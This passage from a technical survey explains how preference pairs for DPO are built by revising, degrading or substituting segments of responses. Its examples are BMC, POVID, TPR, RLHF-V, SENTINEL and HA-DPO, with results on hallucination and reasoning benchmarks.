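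In the Paris example, ordinary DPO gives a loss of 0.654 however the preferred response's gain of 0.5 is spread over its words. With the weights, the loss depends on which words gain. Suppose "Three" has a probability of 0.4 and "Two" a probability of 0.5, so that with $\delta = 3$ their weights are 3.5 and 3. Suppose also that the dispreferred response's whole drop of 0.3 falls on "Two". The loss is 0.563 if "Three" gains 0.56 and each of the other words loses 0.02, but 0.620 if "Three" gains 0.05 and each of the others gains 0.15. Learning the count therefore lowers the weighted loss more than learning to write "are in Paris".

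The same inverse rule applies to dispreferred responses, so wrong tokens receive the heaviest penalty when the model considers them unlikely, even though it is more prone to produce likely ones. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability, while the tokens after it have much higher ones. For example, once "13" has begun a wrong answer, the words that follow may be natural. A rule that penalised probable tokens would mostly affect these continuations, whereas the inverse rule concentrates the penalty on the point where the response goes wrong.

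### What the revisions and the weights each contribute

Each part can be tested alone, by training with ordinary DPO on the revised pairs or by applying the weights to the original pairs. In the table below, the question-answering and mathematics scores are average accuracies for Llama-2-7B. The other scores are win rates for Llama-3-8B on two general-instruction benchmarks, where another model judges the responses. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's.

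| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
| Revised pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

On the first three measures, the revised data helps more than the weights do, and using both gives roughly the sum of the two gains. In question answering, revision alone adds 2.1 points, the weights alone add 1.2, and both together add 3.8. The gains in mathematics are small enough that chance could explain them.

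On general instructions, training on revised pairs raises the length-controlled win rate by 4.6 points, but the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score both fall slightly. These drops are within sampling error, so the safest reading is that judges liked the responses about as much as before, even though they were about a quarter shorter. Llama seems to have learned to do equally well in fewer words, perhaps because a revised response stays closer in length to the dispreferred one, which weakens the longer-is-better signal in UltraFeedback. That would be a success for matching, but a different one from teaching the model to give better answers.

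The results for Mistral-7B are somewhat more favourable. Revision alone raised the model's length-controlled rate from 15.1% to 18.6%, its raw rate from 13.3% to 13.8%, and its Arena-Hard score from 13.6% to 15.9%.

Other changes to the loss can compete with the full BMC method. SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length and needs no reference model, scored 26.6% on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B and the original pairs, compared with 18.1% for BMC. On the length-controlled measure, SimPO scored 21.3% and BMC 22.4%. BMC's lead over ordinary DPO was larger on a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B, with a length-controlled rate of 45.1% against 36.3% and an Arena-Hard score of 40.9% against 33.6%. Jiang and colleagues report only the full method for that model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the revisions and how much from the weights.

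### Making a good response worse

Making a response worse is useful when a correct one already exists. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, did this for models that describe images and often mention things that aren't there. Two descriptions sampled from such a model may both be wrong, in which case even the preferred one teaches a mistake. Their method, POVID, avoids this by using 17,000 reference answers from an existing dataset as the preferred responses. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, adds plausible false details to each one to make the dispreferred response.

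In captions, GPT-4V adds objects that often appear alongside those in the image, changes the relations between things, or alters attributes such as colour. In answers that involve reasoning, it introduces subtle errors into the reasoning and changes the conclusion only if the errors require it.

One caption describes two men in a small boat with a television. In the false version, the men have fishing poles, the one who was standing is sitting, and both men are watching the television instead of only one of them. Most of the remaining text is the same. But the false caption has 107 words and the true one has 89, because describing things that aren't there takes extra words. If most of the edits work this way, the target model can also lower the loss by writing shorter captions.

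Zhou, Cui and colleagues used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs. On the CHAIR benchmark, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 66.8% to 39.6%. Some of this drop could come from shorter captions, where there is less room to name a wrong object. DPO on a dataset in which people had corrected false passages lowered the share to 44.6%. Pairs made by degrading responses did better here than pairs made by correcting them, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

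The errors GPT-4V invents may differ from those the target model tends to make. POVID therefore has a second stage, which adds noise to the image and has the target model predict each next token from the noisy image and the correct text so far. With less visual information, the model relies more on word associations. After "a knife and", for example, it may predict "fork" although the picture shows a plate. These predictions form additional dispreferred responses. With both kinds of dispreferred response, the share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell to 31.8%.

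The model being trained can also write the worse version itself. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) prompted models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to insert factual errors, faulty logic or fabrications into good answers from UltraFeedback. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 42.4% to 60.2%, compared with 51.0% after training on UltraFeedback's own responses. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 36.2% to 55.0%, but its accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 68.5% to 62.9%.

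Rao and colleagues trained with KTO, which takes single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs, so their results provide little evidence of how DPO would handle the same edits. But they suggest that even a fairly small model can produce errors useful for training.

### Does the direction of the edit matter?

Jiang and colleagues compared improving the dispreferred response with degrading the preferred one, under otherwise similar conditions. They tested each direction with and without giving the reviser the other response. The first four rows below appear to use BMC's token weights, so the right baseline is the result for unedited pairs with the same weights.

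| Edit | Other response shown | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the dispreferred response | yes | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Improve the dispreferred response | no | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Degrade the preferred response | yes | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Degrade the preferred response | no | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |
| No edit | – | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |

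Improving a response gave better results than degrading one in all three columns. But degrading with the other response as a guide still beat unedited pairs in question answering and on general instructions. For general instructions, showing the reviser the other response mattered almost as much as whether it improved or degraded the response. Without that guide, which is roughly how CLAIR works, the win rate after improving was 2.6 points lower.

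Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at producing low-quality text because developers train them mainly to produce good text. As evidence, they report that the improved responses had an average similarity in meaning of 0.88 to the original preferred responses, whereas the degraded ones had only 0.73 to the original dispreferred responses. However, this gap could appear even if the reviser were very good at making mistakes, because correct answers to a question tend to resemble each other more than wrong answers do.

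Newer evidence suggests that models can at least make an answer worse on request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) introduced four kinds of error, such as swapped entities and reversed causes, into responses from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In a manual check, annotators judged 92.2% of the corrupted responses invalid. This doesn't show that the errors resemble the target model's natural mistakes, which is the stricter standard Jiang and colleagues had in mind.

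The advantage of improving could also come from the source of the mistakes. When a reviser improves the target model's answer, the dispreferred response contains a mistake that this model really made. When a reviser degrades a reference solution, it introduces a mistake that the target model may be unlikely to make. This could explain the difference in question answering and mathematics, but not the difference on general instructions, where other models had written both original responses and the gap was widest, at 3.5 points.

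The quality of the preferred response may better explain that gap. Many preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from fairly weak models, and GPT-4 may have written something better when it improved the dispreferred one. Degrading keeps the weak model's response as the preferred one. In question answering and mathematics, the preferred response was already a reference solution, so GPT-4 had little room to surpass it, and the gaps between the two directions were only 0.5 and 0.9 points. These results fit this explanation, but a proper test would compare the two directions using preferred responses of equal quality.

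Whether a developer improves or degrades responses often depends on the quality of the ones they already have, and a mixed dataset allows both. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) does both to build preference data about how tutors respond to pupils' mistakes. For each suboptimal response, a model writes four revised versions and another that improves guidance, coherence and two other qualities at once. For each optimal response, it writes one version that is less factual and one that is worse in every respect.

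A reviser that only improves responses leaves its habits of style only on the preferred side. If it also degrades about as many responses, those habits appear on both sides and should largely average out over the dataset, provided that it writes in much the same style when it makes a response worse.

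## How does a reference model substitute segments into an original response?

Topic-level Preference Rewriting (TPR) makes both responses in a pair from one original. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to reduce hallucinations (false statements about an image) in vision-language models. The reference model describes an image and produces alternatives for each claim in its description. A second model scores the claims, and the reference model then rewrites the description twice, once with the best alternatives and once with the worst. Because the reference model writes all the text, its style should appear in both responses, whereas in CLAIR the outside reviser's style appeared in only one.

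### From ten descriptions to a pool of claims

In the main experiments, the reference model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is small and old by current standards. For each image, it sampled ten descriptions in answer to a prompt such as "What are the main elements in this image?" It then split every description into claims, following a prompt to extract the facts, leave out opinions, and write each fact as a sentence that makes sense on its own. For example, "a fork and a knife on the table" could become one sentence about the fork and another about the knife.

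The next step groups claims from different descriptions by topic, so that a claim about the clock can replace only another claim about the clock. Two claims go in the same group if the reference model confirms that they describe the same topic and if they refer to roughly the same part of the image. To check the second condition, He and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors in a common space. They measured each claim's similarity to every patch of the image, which gives a map for each claim, and required a correlation above 0.9 between the two maps. This separates claims that sound alike but concern different things, such as two people at opposite ends of a table. In a trial with 8,000 pairs, dropping either condition more than doubled the share of responses with invented objects after training, from 5.9% to about 13%.

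The reference model then turns each claim into an open question and answers it from the image. For example, "The time on the Big Ben is 3:30" becomes "What time is on the Big Ben?" The new answers join the pool of alternatives for that topic.

Working on one topic at a time makes it much easier to obtain a fully correct description. Suppose that a description contains twelve claims, each with an independent 70% chance of being right. Only 1.4% of descriptions will be fully correct, and the chance that ten sampled descriptions include a fully correct one is 13%. But the chance that ten alternatives for a single topic include a right one is over 99.99%, so a correct claim will almost always be available for all twelve topics. Real errors are not always independent, however. If the model misreads the clock in the same way every time, all the alternatives for that topic will be false.

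To score the pool, the reference model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the time on the Big Ben 3:30?" The labeller, a larger model called LLaVA-NeXT-34B, receives the image and the question. The score of a claim $u$ is

$$S(u) = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{no}).$$

If the labeller gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, the claim scores 0.5. A claim with 15% for "yes" and 80% for "no" scores −0.65. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because the model could also begin its answer with another word.

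*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already scored responses claim by claim. They counted the claims for which "no" was more probable than "yes" and preferred the response with fewer of them. People agreed with 96.7% of these labels, compared with 66.7% when the labeller judged each response as a whole. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned absent objects in 54.5% of its responses before training, 53.1% after training on the whole-response labels, and 20.6% after training on the claim-based ones.

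Counting errors is enough for choosing between complete responses, but TPR needs a graded score because it has to rank the alternatives within a topic. A labeller that says yes too readily should also affect this ranking less than it affects an error count, because it may raise all the scores for a topic by similar amounts. The count would then miss errors, but the order of the alternatives would stay much the same.

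### Putting the claims into a template

One of the ten original descriptions, chosen at random, serves as the template. In He and colleagues' "greedy" strategy, the preferred response uses the highest-scoring alternative for each topic in the template, and the dispreferred response uses the lowest-scoring one.

The lowest-scoring claims are often blatant errors, and a model may learn little from avoiding mistakes it would rarely make. The curriculum strategy therefore moves on to less obvious errors. The first 60% of training uses greedy pairs. In the next 20%, the false claims come from the bottom fifth of the pool, and in the last 20% they come from the fifth above that. For a topic with ten alternatives, the preferred response would always contain the best one, while the dispreferred response would first contain the worst, then one of the two worst, and finally the third or fourth worst.

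Each claim is a full sentence, and pasting several into a paragraph would make it clumsy, so the reference model works them into the answer. It receives the image, the question, the template and the chosen claims, which the prompt calls "tips". The prompt instructs it to overwrite the part of the answer that each tip concerns, make "minimal modifications", and keep the original style and format. If a tip conflicts with the image, the model must follow the tip. Otherwise, it might use the image to correct the false claim meant for the dispreferred response.

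In one example from He and colleagues, the template describes a table with two pizzas, a fork, a knife, a cup, a bowl, a bottle and two people. The preferred response keeps the first three sentences word for word and drops the people and the bowl. The curriculum strategy's dispreferred response is the same, except that it keeps the bowl and differs in a few connecting words.

The greedy strategy's dispreferred response is reworded throughout. It begins "The main elements in this image are", which echoes the question. It describes the pizzas as being on paper plates, with one larger than the other, lists the cutlery, cup and bowl in a single sentence, and adds that someone has set the table for a meal. Of the distinct words in this response and the preferred one, 47% appear in both, compared with 90% for the curriculum version. The prompt asks for minimal changes in both cases, so that instruction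 doesn't guarantee closely matched wording. One plausible reason for the difference is that the greedy strategy changed more claims in this example, which left less of the original wording to preserve.

The preferred response is also the shortest, with 84 words against 96 for the curriculum version and 107 for the greedy one. The same is true in all four examples that He and colleagues print, where the preferred response is 3 to 23 words shorter than the curriculum version. In these cases "substitution" often means deletion, presumably because the most accurate way to correct a mention of an absent bowl is to remove it. Four examples can't establish a bias across the dataset, but a model could lower the loss on all four by naming fewer objects, which would also reduce its hallucination rate. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by removing pairs with very short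 preferred responses until the average difference in length was less than one word.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

He and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 20,000 pairs with ordinary DPO. Their main test was Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with those that annotators found in the image. The share of responses with invented objects fell from 53.6% to 4.0% after training on greedy pairs, and to 3.4% with the curriculum. In the same comparison, the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model scored 8.5% and the POVID model 48.1%.

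Object HalBench covers only common objects. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to a wider range of questions, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 51.0% to 31.2% with greedy pairs and to 30.2% with the curriculum.

Shorter descriptions may explain part of the improvement, but are unlikely to explain all of it. If the model had only learned to write less, its answers should have become less useful. Instead, its score on LLaVA-Bench, which tests conversation, description and reasoning, rose from 59.7 to 69.2 with greedy pairs and to 71.1 with the curriculum.

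The curriculum did slightly better than the greedy strategy on every benchmark. Its largest gains were on RefoMB, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built for RLAIF-V, where it scored 20.8 percentage points higher on questions about quantities and 35.7 points higher on questions about spatial relations. But RefoMB's development set has only 99 questions, so each category may contain very few. The curriculum version also used the partly trained model to generate each new batch of pairs, which keeps the text closer to what the target model currently writes. Some of the gain may come from these updates rather than from the harder errors.

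TPR does not lead on every benchmark in the comparison by He and colleagues. RLAIF-V had a slightly lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (29.2%), and three other methods had a higher overall score on it. POVID was 0.2 points more accurate on AMBER, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B did marginally better on the adversarial part of POPE, which asks about objects that often appear together. The curriculum version of TPR scored 71.1 on LLaVA-Bench and 33.3 on MMStar, the two general benchmarks, while the best other models scored 73.2 and 34.3.

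The effect on general ability also depends on the test. He and colleagues found that the model kept or improved its general ability. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a worse result when they tested an earlier version of TPR in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. It reduced invented objects to 5.6%, but it scored 25.7 on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills, compared with 31.0 for the untrained model. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images, was 75.9% instead of 78.5%. The later version may not have this problem, but these figures are a reason to test for it.

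The method needs no larger model if LLaVA-1.5-7B scores the claims itself. Self-labelling reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 5.8%, close to the 4.0% achieved with the larger labeller. On MMHal-Bench, however, it reduced the rate only to 44.8%, compared with 31.2% with the larger labeller. The small model seems better at recognising invented objects than other mistakes. He and colleagues also tried self-labelling with the even smaller Qwen-VL-2B, whose rate of invented objects fell from 42.4% to 19.5%. When LLaVA-NeXT-34B ranked complete responses instead, the rate fell only to 36.5%.

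They estimate that generating enough TPR pairs for a given reduction in hallucinations costs about $10. A comparable reduction cost over $30 when GPT-4V corrected the preferred responses. The TPR figure is based on cloud prices for open models, and all of these prices are now out of date. TPR saves money because it uses cheap models, even though the procedure is laborious. If each of the ten descriptions contains eight claims, a single image gives 80 claims to group, turn into questions and score.

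### Which steps account for the gain?

He and colleagues repeated the training with 8,000 pairs, changing one part of the method at a time. The table also includes four methods without topic-level substitution.

| Pairs used for training | Responses with invented objects | Accuracy on AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, greedy strategy | 5.9% | 82.1% |
| One sampled description instead of ten | 7.2% | 80.2% |
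| No new answers to questions about single claims | 12.6% | 77.9% |
| Alternatives chosen at random | 29.7% | 78.9% |
| Only the preferred response edited | 6.4% | 76.8% |
| No rewriting to fit claims into the template | 35.5% | 80.1% |
| Complete responses, ranked by their claims | 9.7% | 80.9% |
| Complete responses, ranked as wholes | 25.5% | 73.5% |
| Preferred response rewritten without topics | 11.3% | 79.3% |
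| Both responses rewritten without topics | 15.6% | 78.4% |

Much of the improvement doesn't require substitution. Ranking complete responses by their claims instead of as wholes reduces the rate of invented objects from 25.5% to 9.7%, and substituting claims reduces it further to 5.9%. TPR therefore helps a developer who already has claim-level scores, but by less than the full fall from 53.6% to 5.9%.

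Omitting the final rewriting hurt performance the most. A likely explanation is that the target model would never write responses with such clumsily pasted claims, so what it learns from these pairs doesn't carry over well to its normal descriptions. An unintended difference between the paired responses is a less likely cause, because the clumsiness affects both. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell by only two points, which fits the first explanation because the model still seems to have learned which claims were true.

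Random choice gave a rate of 29.7% with the same pool and the same rewriting, so it is not enough for the text to resemble the model's own. The claims also have to differ reliably in quality.

Editing only the preferred response leaves the template as the dispreferred one. This resembles CLAIR, except that the corrections come from the target model's own pool of claims. It did almost as well as editing both responses on invented objects (6.4% against 5.9%, a difference that could be chance), but its accuracy on AMBER was 5.3 points lower. The choice therefore depends on what the developer wants to improve.

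When a model rewrote the response without working topic by topic, editing both the preferred and dispreferred responses did worse than correcting only the preferred one. According to He and colleagues, the cause is the same mismatch that POVID's second stage was meant to reduce. They found that GPT-4V's false claims were spread unevenly across types of hallucination, while the target model's own errors were spread more evenly.

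### Segment corrections by people

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators, rather than a reference model, directly corrected the false segments in descriptions and answers from Muffin, a vision-language model. The corrected version became the preferred response, and Muffin's original became the dispreferred one.

Correcting segments in place is meant to reduce accidental differences between preferred and dispreferred responses. Some of these are consistent, such as certain words appearing more often in preferred responses. Others are random variations in wording, which favour neither side but obscure the intended difference, so the model needs more pairs to learn it.

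The dataset was small, with about 1,400 prompts. Annotators changed an average of 2.65 segments per response, and the corrected responses averaged 64.4 words. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The rest concerned attributes, actions and other errors.

Because most of each response stays the same, the training also gives extra weight to the corrected tokens. If $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $C$ the set of corrected ones, the score of a response is

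$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|U| + \gamma |C|}\left[\sum_{t \in U} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log p_t\right], \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. This score replaces the ordinary log-probability in the DPO loss. The divisor keeps longer responses from getting larger totals. In a response of 60 tokens with 6 corrected ones, the corrected tokens have 10% of the weight if $\gamma = 1$ and 36% if $\gamma = 5$. BMC's weights for edited tokens depend on the model's confidence, whereas $\gamma$ is the same for every corrected token.

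The trained model mentioned invented objects in 12.2% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 50.5% for Muffin. When people checked a broader set of answers for any kind of hallucination, the share containing one fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Some of this improvement came from other changes. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions about images and stopped cropping the training images, because cropping can remove objects that a caption mentions. On LLaVA-Bench, the model's scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning.

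He and colleagues acknowledge that these human corrections reduced hallucinations with less data than TPR needed, though TPR overtook them as its dataset grew to 20,000 pairs. Human corrections may work less well for a model that didn't generate the original text. In the RLAIF-V experiments, Yu and colleagues found invented objects in 28.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers after training it on the corrected Muffin responses, compared with 10.1% after training it on pairs sampled from LLaVA itself. The amount of data may have differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model generated the text.

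### Alternative sentences after the same opening

SENTINEL, a method by Peng and colleagues, also controls what a pair contains, by stopping both responses after one sentence. The target model starts describing an image and samples several candidates for the next sentence. A parser extracts the objects in each candidate, and two object detectors look for them in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors miss the same object, and as correct if both find every object. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.

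The method then pairs a correct sentence, which is the preferred one, with a hallucinated one. Both sentences share the same context, which consists of the image, the prompt and the description so far. The preferred sentence must mention something already in the context, which helps it follow naturally. The method appends a correct sentence to the description and repeats the procedure for the next one.

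Checking for agreement between the two detectors reduced the share of the trained model's responses that mentioned invented objects to 6.6%, from 14.3% and 12.3% when the pairs were based on each detector separately. In another comparison, the rate was 4.3% when uncertain objects were ignored, 8.3% when they were treated as absent, and 10.3% when they were treated as present.

TPR can change a claim in the middle of a description. The text after the change still matches in both responses, but it no longer cancels in the loss. SENTINEL pairs avoid this because they end with the sentence that differs. Those final sentences are less closely matched than the ones in the pizza example, because the model samples them separately and they can describe entirely different objects.

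Training on 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 images reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses that mentioned invented objects from 52.7% to 4.3%. The model's MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 32.6, and its accuracy on VQAv2 hardly changed. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 46.0% to 3.3%. He et al. report a slightly lower rate of 3.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but they used more than twice as many pairs.

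Peng and colleagues also trained on 8,600 pairs of complete captions, one with as few false objects as possible and the other with as many, which gave a rate of 10.1% instead of 4.3%. The log-probabilities of these captions changed more during training, which may have made learning less stable. The result favours short, local contrasts, although the complete captions also differed in length and in the number of errors per pair.

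The shared context cancels in the loss, but it can still influence training because it determines the situation in which the model learns to choose between the two sentences. The hallucination rate after training was 14.3% when the context contained a hallucinated sentence, 8.6% when it was the model's most likely continuation, which may or may not contain an error, and 4.3% when it was free of hallucinations. Peng and colleagues had found that one false object makes others more likely later in the description, so learning to avoid the first error is particularly useful.

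### Rewriting a span while keeping the answer

The same approach can target how a model reasons without changing the final answer. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studied models that can run Python code while solving competition mathematics. Such a model may test many cases and treat the pattern as proven, or skip a derivation because the code has already returned a number. The answer can be right even though the solution doesn't justify it.

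GPT-4.1 generated the preferred response from the problem plus one added sentence, an instruction to treat code and its results as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. Only solutions with the correct final answer were kept. GPT-4.1 then made the dispreferred response by rewriting one span of the preferred response so that it relied too heavily on the code.

In each solution, the researchers chose the two longest spans of text that follow a code block, because these usually contain the most reasoning. They sampled two rewrites of each span from GPT-4.1, prompting it to omit some of the algebra or logic but leave the code and its output untouched and keep every partial and final result. A filter removed rewrites that changed a partial or final result. The rest of the solution is the same in both responses, so neither the answer nor the code can explain why one is labelled as preferred.

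Other cues still distinguish the preferred span from the dispreferred one. The rewriting prompt suggests phrases such as "the computation suggests..." for the dispreferred version, and a model could lower the loss by avoiding those phrases while still skipping the derivation. Leaving out steps also tends to make the dispreferred span shorter. Comparing the two spans for stock phrases and length would show how serious these problems are.

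Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the pairs with DPO and tested it on 1,000 problems. In the table, missing steps are the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. For the win rate, GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with those of the original GPT-4.1 with code. A separate model, trained to check individual steps, judged step correctness. The last three measures cover only problems with a correct final answer.

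| GPT-4.1 with code | Correct answers | Missing steps | Win rate | Step correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With the added instruction | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| After DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The gain in correct answers is well within sampling error, which is expected because the two responses in each pair always have the same answer. The 58.2% win rate is better evidence of a change in reasoning. It covers at most about 276 problems, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the improvement over 50% is probably real. The trained model also omitted fewer reference steps.

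Although the win rate improved, the step-correctness score fell by 2.6 points compared with the original model. This may not mean that the mathematics got worse, because longer derivations contain more steps that can go wrong, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that step-correctness checkers are unreliable on long solutions. Part of the improvement in win rate could come from the preferred solutions rather than the rewritten spans, since GPT-4.1 wrote all the preferred solutions with the extra instruction in its prompt. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on the preferred solutions alone would show how much the rewritten spans contribute.

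## How is style kept the same in both responses?

When a reviser edits only one response in each pair, the two responses end up differing in style. One direct remedy is to have the reviser rewrite the other response too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Hallucinations* after training on pairs with only one edited response had damaged their model.

### Correctness and GPT-4's style arrive together

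HA-DPO starts with detailed descriptions of images by a vision-language model. GPT-4 checks each sentence against written annotations of the image and replaces those it judges false. The original description becomes the dispreferred response and the corrected one the preferred response. Long descriptions by these models almost always contain an error, so nearly every preferred response contains sentences from GPT-4, while the dispreferred responses contain none.

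Zhao and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses and found clearly different distributions. They attribute the difference to the change of author, not to the false claims.

Training on the original pairs made MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model from 2023, less and less fluent, until it produced the same word or sentence over and over. The repetition score is the number of different four-word sequences in a description divided by the total number of four-word sequences, so a text without repetition scores 100%. Before this training, the model scored 98.0%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it scored 25.9% after training on the original pairs, but 90.0% after training on pairs in which GPT-4 had rewritten both responses.

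They explain that when the styles differ, the two terms of the gradient differ greatly in every pair, and the weighting factor no longer keeps training stable. The gradients they recorded were much smoother with matched styles. When the styles differed, it probably also mattered that the dispreferred style was MiniGPT-4's own, so each training step made that style less likely relative to GPT-4's.

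A larger $\beta$ also prevents much of the damage. With $\beta = 1.0$, the fluency scores were 91.8% without style matching and 95.4% with it. But a large $\beta$ limits what the model learns about hallucinations. In another test, 56.7% of MiniGPT-4's sentences contained a hallucination at $\beta = 1.0$, compared with 51.4% at $\beta = 0.6$.

### What rewriting both sides does to a pair

GPT-4 wrote three new versions of each description, following an instruction to keep every detail and add no new information. The 2,000 images gave 6,000 preferred and 6,000 dispreferred descriptions. Questions and answers based on the descriptions added about 10,000 pairs, for a total of 16,000. After the rewriting, the log-likelihood distributions of the preferred and dispreferred responses largely overlapped.

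That overlap is encouraging, but two texts can have the same log-likelihood and still differ in style. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, MiniGPT-4 describes a group of skiers in 82 words. GPT-4's corrected description has 67 words and leaves out the trees and the blue sky because the annotations didn't mention them. The three rewrites of the false description have 83, 90 and 97 words, while those of the corrected one have only 38, 40 and 49.

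The rewriting made the difference in length much larger. GPT-4 merged the repetitive sentences of the corrected description and dropped its remark about adventure, but it embellished the false one with skiers who "joyfully descend" and a "thirst for adventure". Both descriptions are in GPT-4's vocabulary, but a model could lower the loss on these pairs by writing short, plain descriptions. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but using the same reviser and prompt for both sides doesn't guarantee a match.

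The trained models improved by very different amounts. On POPE's questions about randomly chosen objects, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. Before training, it answered "yes" to 98.7% of these questions, so much of the gain came from answering "yes" less often. In its descriptions, the share of sentences with a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%, according to GPT-4. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which started out better, improved from 89.6% to 90.5% on the same questions and from 36.7% to 34.0% in its descriptions. On MME, a test of perception and reasoning, MiniGPT-4's total score rose from 932 to 1,326, while LLaVA's fell from 1,866 to 1,817.

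Zhao and colleagues report no hallucination rates for models trained on the unmatched pairs, so none of these figures isolates the effect of matching on accuracy. Their evidence for matching is that it keeps training stable.

### A shared style that isn't the target model's own

Peng and colleagues object that rewriting makes both responses less like the target model's own writing. The model then learns to choose between two texts it would rarely produce, and less of what it learns may carry over to its own text.

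Both sentences in each SENTINEL pair come from the target model. SENTINEL tests whether this matters by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 pairs in which GPT-4 rewrote both sentences so that they still fitted the context. With the rewritten pairs instead of the originals, the share of responses with invented objects rose from 4.3% to 4.8%, and accuracy on AMBER fell from 76.1% to 75.0%. The MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3, close to the model's 31.1 before preference training.

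These differences are small, and the first could easily be chance, but rewriting made the results worse on all five reported measures. Matching the style of the two responses has a much larger benefit. MiniGPT-4 lost most of its fluency at $\beta = 0.1$ without a match, while LLaVA, trained on responses that matched in a foreign style, still gave about nine-tenths fewer responses with invented objects than before training. The comparison is indirect, because the two experiments used different models and because GPT-4 has less room to change the style of a single sentence than of a whole description. Still, a developer who has to choose should prefer a foreign style in both responses to a foreign style in only one.

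Another result from Peng and colleagues suggests that rewritten pairs do little harm in a mixed dataset. LLaVA trained only on the rewritten HA-DPO pairs mentioned invented objects in 37.0% of its responses and scored 30.6 on MM-Vet. When they added 6,000 of their own SENTINEL pairs, the rate fell to 8.0% and the MM-Vet score rose to 33.5, which was higher than with SENTINEL pairs alone.

It is better, where possible, for both responses to be in the target model's own style. TPR aims for this by having the reference model do the rewriting and telling it to keep the original style.

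### Sharing the reasoning and limiting the length

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the two responses in a pair can also differ accidentally in their reasoning. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) removed these differences by using the same reasoning in both responses.

The task was to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voice of a fictional character. The target model, Qwen3-1.7B, first plans the rewrite and then writes the sentence. For the dispreferred response, the same model received a prompt without the list of the character's typical words and punctuation, so it wrote a faithful but bland sentence. Zhu then replaced the reasoning in the dispreferred response with the reasoning from the preferred one. Because both responses begin with the same reasoning, it cancels in the loss.

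The main measure was a style score that was set to zero if the sentence strayed too far from the original meaning. The model scored 0.610 before DPO, 0.610 after DPO with separate reasoning, and 0.632 after DPO with shared reasoning. Without the meaning requirement, the two DPO versions scored almost the same for style (0.731 and 0.730), so sharing the reasoning seems to have helped the model preserve meaning rather than write more strongly in character. The advantage is uncertain because the test set has only 150 sentences and the model did better with separate reasoning on one of the eight characters.

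With separate reasoning, the model ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, and the preferred response's lead grew from 0.26 to 3.26 by step 220. Zhu takes this as a sign that the model had found a shortcut in the reasoning. An intended difference that was easy to learn could produce the same results during training, but a shortcut is more plausible because the main score didn't improve.

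Because both responses share a plan, the bland sentence follows one that calls for distinctive writing, a combination the model may rarely produce. This was useful to Zhu, who wanted to correct a model that sometimes planned the right style and then failed to carry it out. In mathematics, attaching a wrong answer to correct reasoning would only teach the model to give the answer its reasoning reached.

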